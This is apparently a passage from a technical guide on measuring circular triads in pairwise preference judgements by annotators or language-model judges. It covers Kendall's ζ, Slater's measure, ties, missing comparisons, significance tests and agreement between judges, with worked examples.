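To estimate how often circular triads occur in the training data, the responses should come from the same models and settings as that data. More varied responses are better for finding out whether the annotator ever chooses in a circle. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* found that separate samples from language models tend to be alike, and that asking one model for four responses with diverse values in a single request gave more variety.

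An annotator who chose by coin toss would produce about 40 circles per pass, but only about five triples would form the same circle in both passes. An annotator who always picked the left-hand response would reverse every choice in the second pass, so no circle would repeat in the same direction. Many repeated circles would therefore need some other explanation.

### A design for a pool of annotators

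For a pool of annotators, the developer needs complete triples both from each person and from the majority. Suppose 21 annotators each compare every pair among five responses to each of ten prompts. Each person makes 100 comparisons, which form 100 triples. The pool therefore produces 2,100 individual triples and 100 triples of majority choices. No majority vote can tie, because 21 is odd and everyone has to choose.

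Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small subset of items to keep costs down. To measure circular triads, the subset should include every pair from each chosen prompt. If each annotator repeated 20 of the 100 pairs at random, fewer than one triple per person would have all three pairs repeated on average, since the chance for any given triple is about 0.2³, or 0.8%. Repeating all ten pairs from each of two prompts also takes 20 comparisons but gives 20 repeated triples. Each person then makes 120 comparisons, for a total of 2,520 across the pool.

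Assigning each pair to three random annotators would need only 300 first-pass judgements instead of 2,100. But the chance that a given annotator judged all three pairs of a triple would be (1/7)³, or 1 in 343. If the developer wants to cover more prompts, it is better to give all annotators the same few prompts and divide the rest among them, with each annotator judging every pair for the prompts they receive.

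With this design, if every annotator chose consistently on a prompt but the majority preferences form a circle, the circle must come from pooling different rankings. If some annotators also chose in circles, the two repeated prompts show how often they repeat the same circular choices.

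## Counting circular triads and computing Kendall's coefficient

When a judge has compared every pair of items, an auditor can calculate the number of circular triads from how many times the judge picked each item, without checking individual triples. Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistency, ζ, compares the number of circular triads with the largest number possible.

### Counting from wins

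Say that an item wins when the judge picks it over another. Any three items have three comparisons between them, so they share three wins. In a circular triad, each item wins once, so none beats both of the others. In every other triple, exactly one item beats both of the others, one wins once and one never wins.

An item with s wins beats both of the others in s(s − 1)/2 triples, one for each pair of items that it beat. Write this number as C(s,2), and the number of triples among all n items, n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6, as C(n,3). Adding up C(s,2) over all the items counts every non-circular triple once. The triples left over are the circular triads, and T is their number:

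T = C(n,3) − Σ C(s,2)

You can compute the sum from losses instead of wins, because every non-circular triple also has exactly one item that loses to the other two. Computing it both ways is a useful check when counting by hand.

Kułakowski (2017), in *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties*, notes that the formula is also faster than checking triples, since the work grows with n² instead of n³. The difference hardly matters for seven responses but would be large for a complete tournament of the 698 families in Pokharel and colleagues' housing data.

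### The largest possible number

Each of the n(n − 1)/2 comparisons gives one item a win, so the total number of wins is fixed. T is largest when Σ C(s,2) is smallest, which happens when the wins are spread as evenly as possible. Suppose one item has p wins and another has q, where p is at least q + 2. Moving one win from the first item to the second subtracts p − 1 from the sum and adds only q, so the sum falls. The sum is therefore smallest when no two items' win counts differ by more than one.

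If n is odd, each item can have exactly (n − 1)/2 wins. One way to arrange this is to place the items in a ring and let each one beat the next (n − 1)/2 going clockwise. The formula for T then gives

Tmax = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − n(n − 1)(n − 3)/8 = n(n² − 1)/24

If n is even, the wins can't be exactly equal. The nearest the items can get is for half of them to have n/2 wins and the other half n/2 − 1. In the ring, each item beats the next n/2 − 1, and the comparisons between opposite items can go either way. The same calculation gives

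Tmax = n(n² − 4)/24

The coefficient is then

ζ = 1 − T/Tmax

It equals 1 only if the choices form a ranking, and 0 only if the wins are as equal as they can be.

### Seven responses worked through

Suppose a judge compares seven responses, labeled A to G, and always picks the one with the earlier letter, except that the judge picks G over B.

| Response | Beats | Wins (s) | C(s,2) |
|---|---|---|---|
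| A | B, C, D, E, F, G | 6 | 15 |
| B | C, D, E, F | 4 | 6 |
| C | D, E, F, G | 4 | 6 |
| D | E, F, G | 3 | 3 |
| E | F, G | 2 | 1 |
| F | G | 1 | 0 |
| G | B | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 21 | 31 |

There are 35 triples, so T = 35 − 31 = 4. The maximum T for seven items is 7 × 48/24 = 14, so ζ = 1 − 4/14, or 0.71. The losses of 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5 also give a sum of 31.

The win counts don't show which triples are circular, so the auditor has to go back to the individual choices. Here the judge picked B over C, C over G, and G over B, and there are similar circles with D, E and F in place of C. All four contain the choice of G over B, while no other choice belongs to more than one. Listing the triads can identify a single comparison that the judge should make again.

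Coin tosses would make a quarter of the 35 triples circular on average, which corresponds to a ζ of about 0.38, so a ζ of 0 doesn't mean that the judge chose at random. Determining whether 0.71 is far enough above 0.38 to rule out random choice requires a separate test.

The meaning of ζ also changes with the number of items. In terms of the cycle rate r, which is T/C(n,3), the coefficient is

ζ = 1 − r × C(n,3)/Tmax

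The multiplier C(n,3)/Tmax equals 4(n − 2)/(n + 1) for odd n and 4(n − 1)/(n + 2) for even n. It is 2.5 for six or seven items and 3.625 for 30, and it approaches 4 as n grows. So the same 10% rate of circular triples gives a ζ of 0.75 for six items, 0.64 for 30 and close to 0.60 for very large sets.

If an annotator judges eight prompts with six responses each and 16 of the 160 triples are circular, r is 10% and ζ is 0.75. If the number of responses varies from prompt to prompt, r is easier to compare than ζ, because random choice gives an average r of 25% for any number of responses.

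Pokharel and colleagues define r in words as the share of triples that are circular, but the denominator in their equation is misprinted as C(n,2), the number of pairs. Using the equation as printed overstates the cycle rate. In the example above, r would be 4/21 instead of 4/35, and ζ would be 0.52 instead of 0.71.

### How much one reversal costs

Now suppose that the judge's one exception to alphabetical order is D over B instead of G over B. The wins are 6, 4, 4, 4, 2, 1 and 0, so T = 35 − 34 = 1 and ζ = 0.93. This is much higher than the 0.71 for G over B, although the judge departs from a ranking only once in each case.

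Reversing a pair creates one circular triad for each response ranked between the two. Reversing B and G creates four triads because four responses lie between them, while reversing B and D creates one because only C lies between them. Reversing two neighbours creates no triads because it produces a different ranking.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, raise this as an objection to counting circles in general. They imagine a set of octagons and a set of triangles, each numbered from 0 to 101. The decision maker prefers higher numbers, with one exception in each set. Octagon 0 beats octagon 2, which creates one circle, and triangle 0 beats triangle 101, which creates 100. They accept that a count of zero indicates transitive preferences, but they think it is unclear how a positive count relates to how close people are to being transitive.

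For sets as large as theirs, ζ hides most of the difference. With 102 items, Tmax is 44,200, so the values of ζ are 0.99998 and 0.998. The objection is much more serious for the small sets of responses that annotators usually see. This table shows what happens when the last item beats the first in an otherwise perfect ranking:

| Items | Circular triads | Tmax | ζ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
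| 5 | 3 | 5 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 4 | 8 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 5 | 14 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 8 | 40 | 0.80 |
| 30 | 28 | 1,120 | 0.98 |

With four responses, one accidental click can lower ζ from 1 to 0. An auditor with only four responses per prompt should therefore look at ζ across many prompts rather than one at a time.

Still, there is a case for penalising the choice of G over B more heavily. Suppose the judge fits the Bradley–Terry model, with odds of 2 to 1 in favour of the higher-ranked of two neighbouring responses. The chance of picking D over B is then 1 in 5, but the chance of picking G over B is only 1 in 33. Picking G is therefore a much bigger departure from the ranking if the judge meant to do it, but if the judge clicked the wrong button, the distance between the two responses doesn't matter.

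### Slater's measure

Slater proposed a measure, i, which is the smallest number of choices that someone would have to reverse to turn the data into a ranking. It is 1 for both the judge who picked G over B and the judge who picked D over B. A ranking that needs only i reversals is called a nearest adjoining order.

There can be several such orders. For the judge who picked G over B, there is only one, the alphabetical order, because reversing that choice is the only single reversal that breaks all four circles. For the judge who picked D over B, reversing any one of the three choices among B, C and D gives a ranking, with those responses in the order BCD, CDB or DBC, A before them, and E, F and G after. So the ranking is less certain for the judge with the higher ζ.

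The two measures can also differ on which judge is more consistent. Suppose another judge departs from alphabetical order twice, picking C over A and F over D. This creates two circular triads (A, B, C and D, E, F), so ζ is 0.86. The triads share no comparison, so breaking both takes two reversals. This judge is more consistent by ζ than the one who picked G over B, but less consistent by Slater's measure.

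Slater's measure is much harder to compute. The obvious method is to count how many choices each possible ranking contradicts. This is practical for audits with six or seven responses per prompt, because a computer can check all 5,040 rankings of seven items instantly, but 20 items have about 2.4 quintillion rankings. *On solving intransitivities in repeated pairwise choices* (Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker, 1995) cites better exact methods, but their computing time still grows exponentially. The problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that stays fast for every large tournament.

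A bigger drawback is that Slater's i gives every choice the same weight. Maas and colleagues developed an alternative for judges who repeat each comparison, and used it in deciding on treatments for cancer of the larynx. Suppose a judge makes each comparison three times and picks A over B all three times, B over C all three times, and C over A twice. The majority choices form a circle. Reversing any one of them would remove it, and i treats the three reversals as equally good. Maas and colleagues' method keeps the two unanimous preferences and reverses C over A, which gives the ranking A, B, C.

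They reason that a unanimous choice is better evidence than a split one. If the judge expresses the true preference 70% of the time, the judge is 12.7 times as likely to express it in all three trials as to contradict it in all three. For a 2–1 split, the ratio is only 2.3. If the unanimous preferences form a circle, the method stops, because the judge's preferences may really be circular and forcing them into a ranking could be a mistake.

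Neither ζ nor i measures whether the judge would produce the same ranking again. Pokharel and colleagues point out that a procedure that picks a new ranking at random each time and follows it will always have a ζ of 1, even though its rankings are unrelated, while one that makes the same circular choices every time will have a low ζ. They recommend measuring repeatability separately with Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs.

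### Ties

The formula for T fails if the judge can declare ties, even if each tie is recorded as half a win for each item. For example, if a judge says that three responses are all equally good, each gets two half-wins, which add up to one win. The formula then gives T = 1 − 0 = 1, although the three responses don't form a circular triad.

Kułakowski extends the coefficient to ties by deciding which triples count as inconsistent:

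| Ties in the triple | Judgements | Kułakowski's classification |
|---|---|---|
| None | A over B, B over C, A over C | Consistent |
| None | A over B, B over C, C over A | Inconsistent |
| One | A ties with B, and both beat C or both lose to C | Consistent |
| One | A over B, B over C, A ties with C | Inconsistent |
| Two | A ties with B, B ties with C, A over C | Inconsistent |
| Three | A, B and C all tie | Consistent |

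More triples can be inconsistent under these rules. Kułakowski proves that the maximum comes from splitting the items into two groups of equal or nearly equal size, with ties in every comparison across the groups and choices within each group that are as circular as possible. Any triple that includes items from both groups then contains one preference and two ties, so it is inconsistent. With six items, all 20 triples are inconsistent, compared with at most eight without ties. With seven items, 33 of the 35 are. As the number of items grows, the maximum share of inconsistent triples approaches 81.25%, compared with 25% without ties.

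The extended coefficient is 1 minus the number of inconsistent triples divided by this larger maximum. In Kułakowski's example with five items, five of the ten triples are inconsistent and the maximum is ten, so the coefficient is 0.5. Values of the extended coefficient aren't comparable with ordinary values of ζ, even for the same data. The judge who picked G over B has a ζ of 0.71 but an extended coefficient of 1 − 4/33, or 0.88.

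The extension also assumes that a tie means the judge finds two items exactly equal, but people often declare a tie because the difference is too small to notice. Suppose a judge comparing seven responses, A to G, can't separate neighbours but always picks the earlier response when two are further apart. A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. Five triples follow this pattern, so the extended coefficient is only 0.85, even though no choices form a circle and the judge has a consistent ranking in mind. In Kułakowski's example, only one of the five inconsistent triples is a circle.

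An auditor measuring circular triads should therefore report them separately from other inconsistent triples. Leaving out every triple that contains a tie is simple, but it removes close items, which are most likely to form circles by accident, so the cycle rate will usually be lower than if the judge had been forced to choose.

### Missing comparisons

If the judge compared only some of the pairs, the auditor can't work out T from the wins, because an item may have few wins simply because it appeared in few comparisons. But the cycle rate among the complete triples is still meaningful. Pokharel and colleagues multiply it by the usual factor to estimate what ζ would have been for the full tournament:

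estimated ζ = 1 − (circular triads found / complete triples) × C(n,3)/Tmax

Suppose there are 30 items and a 40% chance of including each pair, which gives about 260 complete triples. If 26 of them are circular, the cycle rate is 10% and the estimate is 1 − 0.10 × 3.625, or 0.64. Dividing the 26 by the Tmax of 1,120 for 30 items would inflate the estimate to 0.98, because it treats every untested triple as transitive.

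The estimate is unbiased if each pair has the same chance of inclusion, independently of the other pairs and of what the judge would choose. Take the judge who picked G over B, and suppose the auditor skips one of the 21 comparisons at random. This leaves 30 complete triples. There are three possible results:

| Skipped comparison | Ways it can happen | Circular triads left | Estimated ζ |
|---|---|---|---|
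| G and B | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Any other comparison in a circular triad | 8 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Any comparison outside the circular triads | 12 | 4 | 0.67 |

The average over the 21 possibilities is 0.71, which is the true value, but no single estimate equals it. With fewer complete triples, the estimates vary more and can be negative. If only four triples among six responses are complete and two of them are circular, the estimate is 1 − 0.5 × 2.5 = −0.25. Replacing negative estimates with 0 biases the auditor's average over many prompts.

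The equal chance of inclusion also matters. If an auditor asks for more comparisons between close responses to settle which is better, the complete triples will contain too many close responses, and the estimated cycle rate will usually be too high.

Even a complete tournament may be only a sample if the auditor wants to know about all the responses a chatbot might give. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya define ζ for such a pool as 1 minus four times the chance that three randomly chosen items form a circular triad. Based on the seven responses with G over B, the estimate for the pool would be 1 − 4 × 4/35, or 0.54, compared with 0.71 for the tournament itself. The two values differ because the proportion of circular triads is multiplied by 4 for an unlimited pool but by only 2.5 for seven items.

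They also provide a way to compute confidence intervals for this value. The method has to allow for some items being much more likely than others to appear in circular triads. In that case, the count typically varies from sample to sample by an amount that grows with n^2.5, compared with n^1.5 under random choice, so an interval based on random choice would be much too narrow. But they guarantee the intervals' accuracy only as the number of items becomes large, so the intervals may be unreliable for six or seven responses.

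### Using the strength of preferences

ζ treats a slight preference and a strong one alike. If the auditor has a margin for each pair, such as a rating of how much better one response is, the margins can be split into a part that fits a ranking and a part that runs in circles. HodgeRank, a method that Jiang and colleagues published in 2011, does this. Singh and Davidov, in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, use the same split as the basis for a statistical model.

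Suppose the judge of the answers about the wine-stained jumper rates A better than B by 1 point, B better than C by 1 point, and C better than A by 3 points. When the judge has compared every pair, each answer's score in the ranking part is its average margin, including a margin of 0 against itself. A gets (1 − 3)/3 = −2/3, B gets (1 − 1)/3 = 0, and C gets (3 − 1)/3 = 2/3.

| Preference | Margin | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
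|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | −2/3 | 5/3 |
| B over C | 1 | −2/3 | 5/3 |
| C over A | 3 | 4/3 | 5/3 |

The cyclic part is the same for all three preferences because it is the total around the circle, 5 points, divided by three. We can compare the sizes of the two parts by adding up squares. The squared margins add up to 11, and the cyclic part accounts for 8.33 of that, or 76%.

The ranking part puts the answers in the order C, B, A. This order contradicts two of the judge's three choices, so Slater's measure would never select it. The split produces it because the two contradicted preferences are slight and the third is strong. If all three margins were equal, the scores would all be 0 and the split would give no ranking. The count of circular triads is 1 in either case.

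Margins can also reveal a cyclic part when there are no circles. Singh and Davidov consider three items whose ranking part gives each item a lead of α over the next, so the first leads the last by 2α. They add a cyclic part of β. The preferences form a circle only if β is more than 2α. But they fail the margin version of strong stochastic transitivity once β is more than half of α, because the first item's lead over the last is then smaller than its lead over the middle one.

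The Bradley–Terry model requires the log-odds of each choice to equal a difference between two scores. If the margins are log-odds, the model fits if and only if the cyclic part is zero. Suppose a judge picks A over B with probability 0.70, B over C with probability 0.80, and A over C with probability 0.60. The more likely choice in each pair follows the ranking A, B, C, so those choices contain no circular triads. But the log-odds are 0.85, 1.39 and 0.41, and their total around the triple is 0.85 + 1.39 − 0.41 = 1.83, whereas Bradley–Terry requires 0.

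Pokharel and colleagues say that ζ summarizes the size of the cyclic part, and that this part is negligible when ζ is near 1. It isn't negligible if the auditor gives every choice a margin of 1. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. Scores that put A one point ahead of B and B one point ahead of C would put A two points ahead of C, but the recorded margin is only 1, so the total around the triple is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 instead of 0. Even in a perfect ranking of seven items, where ζ = 1, the cyclic part accounts for 24% of the sum of squared margins. For a given number of items, the cyclic part grows steadily as ζ falls, so an auditor can still use ζ to rank judges by the size of their cyclic parts. But coding choices as margins adds no information about how strong the preferences are.

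Useful margins require more data. Log-odds require repeated choices, and they are infinite if the judge always picks the same item. Strength ratings need only one judgement per pair, but the auditor must decide how many points "slightly better" and "much better" are worth. If C over A counted for 2 points instead of 3 in the jumper example, the ranking part would still give C, B, A, but the cyclic share would rise from 76% to 89%.

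If some pairs are missing, HodgeRank further divides the cyclic part into two components, one for circles within triples and one for longer circles that can't be broken down into complete triples. The second component would show up in a ring of four items with no comparisons between opposite items, where the cycle rate is undefined.

With four or more items, the split gives the size of the cyclic part but doesn't identify the triads responsible for it. Singh and Davidov show that a circle among items 2, 3 and 4 has the same margins as a combination of circles among the three triples that include item 1. Seven items have 35 triples, but only 15 of the circles are independent. Singh and Davidov therefore look for the smallest set of triads that accounts for the cyclic part. They acknowledge that this assumes the true structure is also the simplest, which generally can't be tested with the data,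 and that sometimes two different sets are equally small.

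## Testing a judge against random choice

In the seven-response example, where the judge follows the alphabet except for picking G over B, ζ is 0.71. Coin tossing would give about 0.38 on average. Whether 0.71 is high enough to rule out coin tossing depends on how much ζ varies from one set of tosses to the next.

### What coin tosses produce

The null hypothesis is that the judge settles every comparison by a separate toss of a fair coin. Three responses have three comparisons and so eight equally likely results, two of which are circles (one in each direction). Each triple is therefore circular with probability 1/4, and the expected number of circular triads is

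E(T) = C(n,3)/4

A single triple adds either 0 or 1 to T, with a variance of 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. These variances simply add up if the triples are uncorrelated, which they are, even when two triples share a comparison. Take the triples ABC and ABD, and suppose A beats B. Then ABC is circular only if B beats C and C beats A, which has probability 1/4, and the same goes for ABD. If B beats A instead, both probabilities are again 1/4. So learning that one triple is circular tells you nothing about the other, and

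Var(T) = 3C(n,3)/16

For seven responses, random choice produces a mean of 8.75 circular triads, with a standard deviation of 2.56. The distribution isn't binomial, because larger groups of triples constrain each other. For example, four responses form four triples, but at most two can be circular.

The expected value of ζ under random choice is 1 minus the ratio of the mean to Tmax, which is 3/(n + 1) for odd n and 3/(n + 2) for even n. It is 0.5 for four or five responses, 0.25 for ten and 0.09 for 30. The same ζ can therefore be worse or better than random choice, depending on the number of responses. With six responses, a ζ of 0.25 means six circular triads, one more than the average under random choice. With ten responses, it is exactly the average. With 30, it means 840 circular triads, more than six standard deviations below the average of about 1,015.

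So for large sets, random choice gives a ζ close to 0. But with 30 responses, a ζ of exactly 0 requires 1,120 circular triads, nearly four standard deviations above the average for coin tossing. A judge who produced that many would be following some circular pattern.

### The exact test

Seven responses form 21 pairs, so a judge's choices can come out in 2²¹ = 2,097,152 ways. Under the null hypothesis that the judge chooses at random, these outcomes are all equally likely, so the p-value for a judge with T circular triads is the share of outcomes with T or fewer.

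The first two counts are easy to check by hand. A tournament with no circles is a ranking, and there are 7! = 5,040 ways to rank seven responses. A tournament with exactly one circle is a ranking in which three neighbours form a circle instead of an order. There are 35 ways to choose the three, two directions for the circle, and 5! = 120 ways to order the circle and the other four responses, which gives 35 × 2 × 120 = 8,400.

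| Circular triads | Tournaments | Probability of this many or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,040 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 8,400 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 21,840 | 0.017 |
| 3 | 33,600 | 0.033 |
| 4 | 75,600 | 0.069 |
| 5 | 90,384 | 0.112 |

The judge who picked G over B has four circles, so p = 0.069. This judge departed from a perfect ranking in only one of 21 choices, but still doesn't pass at the usual 5% level. The judge who picked D over B has one circle, so p = 0.006.

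Published figures agree. For seven items, OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences, lists 21,840 in *Number of n node tournaments that have exactly two circular triads* and 33,600 in *Number of n-node tournaments that have exactly three circular triads*. Harris and McShane (2024), in *Counting Tournaments with a Specified Number of Circular Triads*, give formulas for every count from 0 to 14 triads, which covers the whole distribution for seven items.

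*Ordinality Consistency Test about Items and Notation of a Pairwise Comparison Matrix*, by Iida, also gives critical values, taken from Kendall and Babington Smith and from a 1962 paper by Alway. For seven items at the 5% level, the limit is three triads, as in the table above. Some of Iida's other limits are lenient. For seven items at the 10% level, Iida allows five triads, although the probability of five or fewer is 0.112. The entry for five items at the 10% level looks like a mistake. Iida allows one triad and cites a probability of 0.117, but that is the chance of no triads, and the chance of one or fewer is 0.234.

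Iida recommends the 10% level, arguing that human decisions are ambiguous by nature. That may suit someone checking their own judgements. But if a developer screens 200 annotators at this level, about 20 would pass even if they all chose at random.

### The chi-square approximation

For larger sets there is an approximation based on the chi-square distribution. To test for fewer circles than random choice would give, compute

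χ² = 8/(n − 4) × (C(n,3)/4 − T − ½) + ν

with ν = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/(n − 4)² degrees of freedom, and find the probability of a value at least this large. With this scaling, the statistic (leaving out the ½) has the same mean, variance and skewness as a chi-square variable. Fewer circles give a larger χ² because T has its longer tail on the low side, whereas chi-square has its longer tail on the high side.

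The ½ is a continuity correction, since T takes only whole-number values while chi-square is continuous. Its sign is easy to get wrong. A test for few circles subtracts it, which makes the test slightly harder to pass, while a test for too many adds it and uses the lower tail. For the judge with four circles among seven responses, ν is 23.3 and χ² is 34.7, which gives p = 0.061. The exact value is 0.069. Omitting the correction would give p = 0.045 and adding it would give 0.033, so either mistake would make the judge pass at the 5% level.

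According to the R documentation, the chi-square approximation may be wrong for fewer than eight items, and it is undefined for four because the formula divides by zero. Otherwise it is good. In *Accuracy of Kendall's Chi-Square Approximation to Circular Triad Distributions*, Knezek, Wallace and Dunn-Rankin (1998) compared it with the exact distributions for 5 to 15 items and found a median difference of 0.0007. The critical values were never off by more than one triad and were nearly always on the cautious side.

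### Few responses, many prompts

A judge can't do better than a perfect ranking, and coin tosses produce one with probability n!/2^(n(n−1)/2). For small sets this is too large for any result to be convincing:

| Responses | Chance of a perfect ranking by coin toss | Most circular triads allowed at 5% | ζ with that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.375 | no result passes | – |
| 5 | 0.117 | no result passes | – |
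| 6 | 0.022 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.002 | 3 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 0.0002 | 7 | 0.65 |
| 9 | 0.000005 | 13 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.0000001 | 20 | 0.50 |

With four responses per prompt, a single prompt can't distinguish a judge from random choice, however careful the judge is. Six responses are barely enough, because the judge must produce a perfect ranking to pass the test. A judge who follows a ranking in 90% of comparisons and makes random errors in the rest has only a 37% chance of producing a perfect ranking of six responses. A good annotator would therefore usually fail.

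The solution is to add up the circles over many prompts. Under the null hypothesis, the tosses for different prompts are independent, so their means and variances add. If an annotator judges eight prompts with six responses each, coin tossing would make 40 of the 160 triples circular on average, with a variance of 30 and a standard deviation of 5.5. An annotator with 16 circles is more than four standard deviations below the mean, and coin tossing would produce so few with a probability well under 1 in 10,000. The cut-off at the 5% level is 30 circles. The judge who slips 10% of the time would average about 14 and would now almost always pass.

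The test can also use four responses per prompt. An annotator choosing at random has a probability of 0.375³, or 0.053, of producing three perfect rankings in a row, and 0.020 of producing four. Twenty prompts with four responses each give 80 triples, and the annotator passes if 13 or fewer are circular. This takes 120 comparisons. Eight prompts with six responses each take the same number but give twice as many triples, so the annotator can pass with up to 19% of them circular, compared with 16% for four responses.

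The prompts needn't all have the same number of responses. An auditor can add up the means, C(n,3)/4, and the variances, 3C(n,3)/16, expected under random choice for each prompt. Larger sets will dominate the total, since a prompt with seven responses has 35 triples and one with four has only four. Testing each prompt separately and counting how many pass doesn't work, because prompts with four or five responses can't pass.

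An auditor can also count the circles that include each response, across all judges, to see whether one response appears in unusually many. Knezek (1978), in *Circular triad distributions with applications to complete paired comparisons data*, derived formulas for the mean and variance of this count. Suppose 21 annotators each compare all pairs among five responses. Every response belongs to six triples per annotator, or 126 in total. If the annotators chose at random, a response would appear in 31.5 circles on average, with a standard deviation of 4.9. A response that appears in 50 is worth rereading. It may be good in a way the others aren't, or individual annotators may be inconsistent about what it is for.

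### Passing and failing

A judge can pass this test easily and still produce many circular triads. Suppose a language model compares every pair among 30 responses and produces 900 circular triads. That is 22% of all triples, only slightly better than the 25% expected from coin tossing, but more than four standard deviations below the mean for random choice. With enough responses, nearly any judge with even a slight preference will pass. The p-value then mostly reflects the number of comparisons, so the cycle rate is more useful.

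A judge can also pass the test while attending to the wrong thing. An annotator who always picks the longer answer has a ζ of 1, and so does one who always picks the left-hand answer if the screen shows each pair in alphabetical order.

Failing the test is also ambiguous, and Kendall and Babington Smith listed some possible reasons, which Iida repeats: the items may be too alike for the judge to tell apart, the quality being judged may not vary along a single dimension, or several effects may be operating at once. In sensory testing, researchers assume that the items can be ranked and test the taster's competence. Iida wants to assume instead that the decision maker is competent and test whether the items can be ranked. The calculation is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the result which assumption was wrong.

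A judge with firm preferences between most pairs of items may even produce circular triads at the same rate as coin tossing. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya describe a large pool of items divided equally into three groups, like rock, paper and scissors. Each group always beats one of the others and loses to the third, and items in the same group are evenly matched. Two-ninths of triples have one item from each group and are always circular. One-ninth come from a single group and are circular a quarter of the time. The rest are never circular. The total is 2/9 + 1/36, or exactly 25%, as with coin tossing. A developer who drops annotators whose ζ is near the chance level might therefore drop someone with firm circular preferences.

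Auditors should also test whether a judge produces more circular triads than coin tossing would. With seven responses, coin tossing produces 13 or more with probability 0.036, and the maximum of 14 with probability 0.001. Carelessness can't easily explain so many. When there are fewer, auditors need repeated choices and tests of stochastic transitivity to separate error from stable circular preferences.

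### Agreement between judges

ζ describes one judge at a time. For several judges, Kendall and Babington Smith proposed a coefficient of agreement, u. Take any two judges and any pair of items, and note whether the judges pick the same item. If S is the share of cases in which they do, over all pairs of judges and all pairs of items, then

u = 2S − 1

Kendall's coefficient of agreement, u, equals 1 if the judges all make the same choices and averages 0 if they all choose at random. With three or more judges, it can't fall far below 0, because at least two of them must agree on each pair. Real Statistics' *Kendall's coefficient of agreement u for paired rankings* gives the minimum for k judges as −1/(k − 1) if k is even and −1/k if k is odd.

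Two extreme cases show how little ζ and u depend on each other. If three judges have the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, each has a ζ of 1. But every comparison splits two to one, so only one of the three pairs of judges agrees on it, and u is −1/3, the lowest possible value. If instead all three judges pick A over B, B over C and C over A, each has a ζ of 0, while u is 1.

Values of u look low even when majorities are clear. If 21 annotators split 14 to 7 on every comparison, 112 of the 210 pairs of annotators agree each time, and u is only 0.07. With very many annotators, the same two-to-one split gives 0.11.

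Bobák, Čmolík and Čadík (2024), in *From Top-Right to User-Right*, used both coefficients to study where people prefer city names to appear on a map. The labels could be in any of eight positions around each dot, and each participant compared all 28 pairs of positions on three different maps. Most of the data came from Mechanical Turk, where people are paid to do small online tasks, so the researchers expected some participants to click through without looking. They flagged anyone who had more than 14 circular triads, the number expected from random choice with eight items, on at least two of the three maps. (The paper prints the inequality the other way round, which would flag the consistent participants.) They also looked at response times and at how often people picked the left-hand map, then decided by hand whom to exclude. They dropped 27% of participants and kept 225.

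That flag is a weak screen for random choice. Someone choosing at random gets more than 14 circles on a given map 48% of the time, and on at least two maps out of three 47% of the time, so the flag would miss more than half of the people who choose at random. Requiring a total of 31 or fewer circles out of the 168 triples on the three maps would let through only about 4% of them, though it would also remove people who really have no preference about where the labels go.

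The remaining participants had an average ζ of 0.67, compared with 0.30 for random choice. This doesn't tell us how consistent people on such sites usually are, because the researchers had already used ζ to help decide whom to keep. Agreement was much lower, with a u of 0.12, so two participants picked the same map about 56% of the time. When Bobák and colleagues divided the participants into three clusters, part of the reason became clear:

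| Cluster | Participants | Average ζ | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers labels directly above, below or beside the dot | 93 | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| Prefers above, below or top right | 41 | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| No strong preference, leaning towards top right | 91 | 0.44 | 0.02 |

The first two clusters contain fairly consistent people with different tastes. The third makes up 40% of the sample and isn't far above chance on either coefficient. It may contain people who were guessing, people who saw no difference, or both.

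### Confidence intervals when responses differ

The test against random choice can't supply a margin of error for ζ. It uses the spread that T would have if the judge chose at random, and an auditor who has ruled out random choice has no reason to expect that spread. The actual spread can be very different if the auditor wants to estimate ζ for all the responses a chatbot might give, because T then also varies with which responses are sampled.

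Suppose that half of a chatbot's possible answers to a prompt are clearly ranked, and the other half are worse than all of those but indistinguishable from one another, so the judge chooses between them at random. Circles then occur only among the indistinguishable answers. A sample of 30 might contain 12 of these, producing about 55 circles, or 18, producing about 204. The number of circles, T, therefore depends far more on which answers are sampled than on the judge's random choices. Its standard deviation is about 73, compared with 28 if the judge chose at random among all 30 answers. A 95% interval for ζ should extend about 0.14 either side of the estimate, but one based on the standard deviation of 28 would extend only 0.05.

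The gap widens with larger samples. Each response belongs to about n²/2 triples, so replacing one that is often in circles with one that never is changes T by an amount that grows with n². The n responses are drawn independently and their effects partly cancel, so their combined effect is typically about √n times that of one response, and the spread grows with n^2.5. If all responses appear in circles equally often, this source of variation disappears. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya show that the spread then grows with n², or with only n^1.5 if every comparison is a coin toss. A judge who picks the better response with probability 0.7, however far apart the two are, is an example of the n² case.

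The auditor doesn't know in advance which case applies, so their method starts by finding out:

1. Estimate how unequally the circles are spread over the responses. If the spread is clearly unequal, use a normal-curve interval based on that inequality.
2. If it isn't, take every set of four responses and find the share that form a ranking. Coin tossing gives 37.5%, and in a very large pool nothing else does. (For the rock–paper–scissors pool it would be about 46%.) If the share is clearly different from 37.5%, simulate the spread of T using random numbers and quantities computed from the judge's own choices.
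3. If neither check finds anything, use the interval for coin tossing.

They tested this on four kinds of simulated judge, with 100 tournaments each, and the 95% intervals contained the true ζ between 93% and 98% of the time. But each tournament had 1,000 items and so required 499,500 comparisons. A developer might collect that many from a language model, but no human annotator could make them all. Their cut-off for the first step, 1/√n, is also too high for most uses. The quantity it applies to cannot exceed 1/64, so it cannot exceed the cut-off in a sample of 4,096 items or fewer. They advise using smaller cut-offs in practice, and an auditor would need them for samples of that size.

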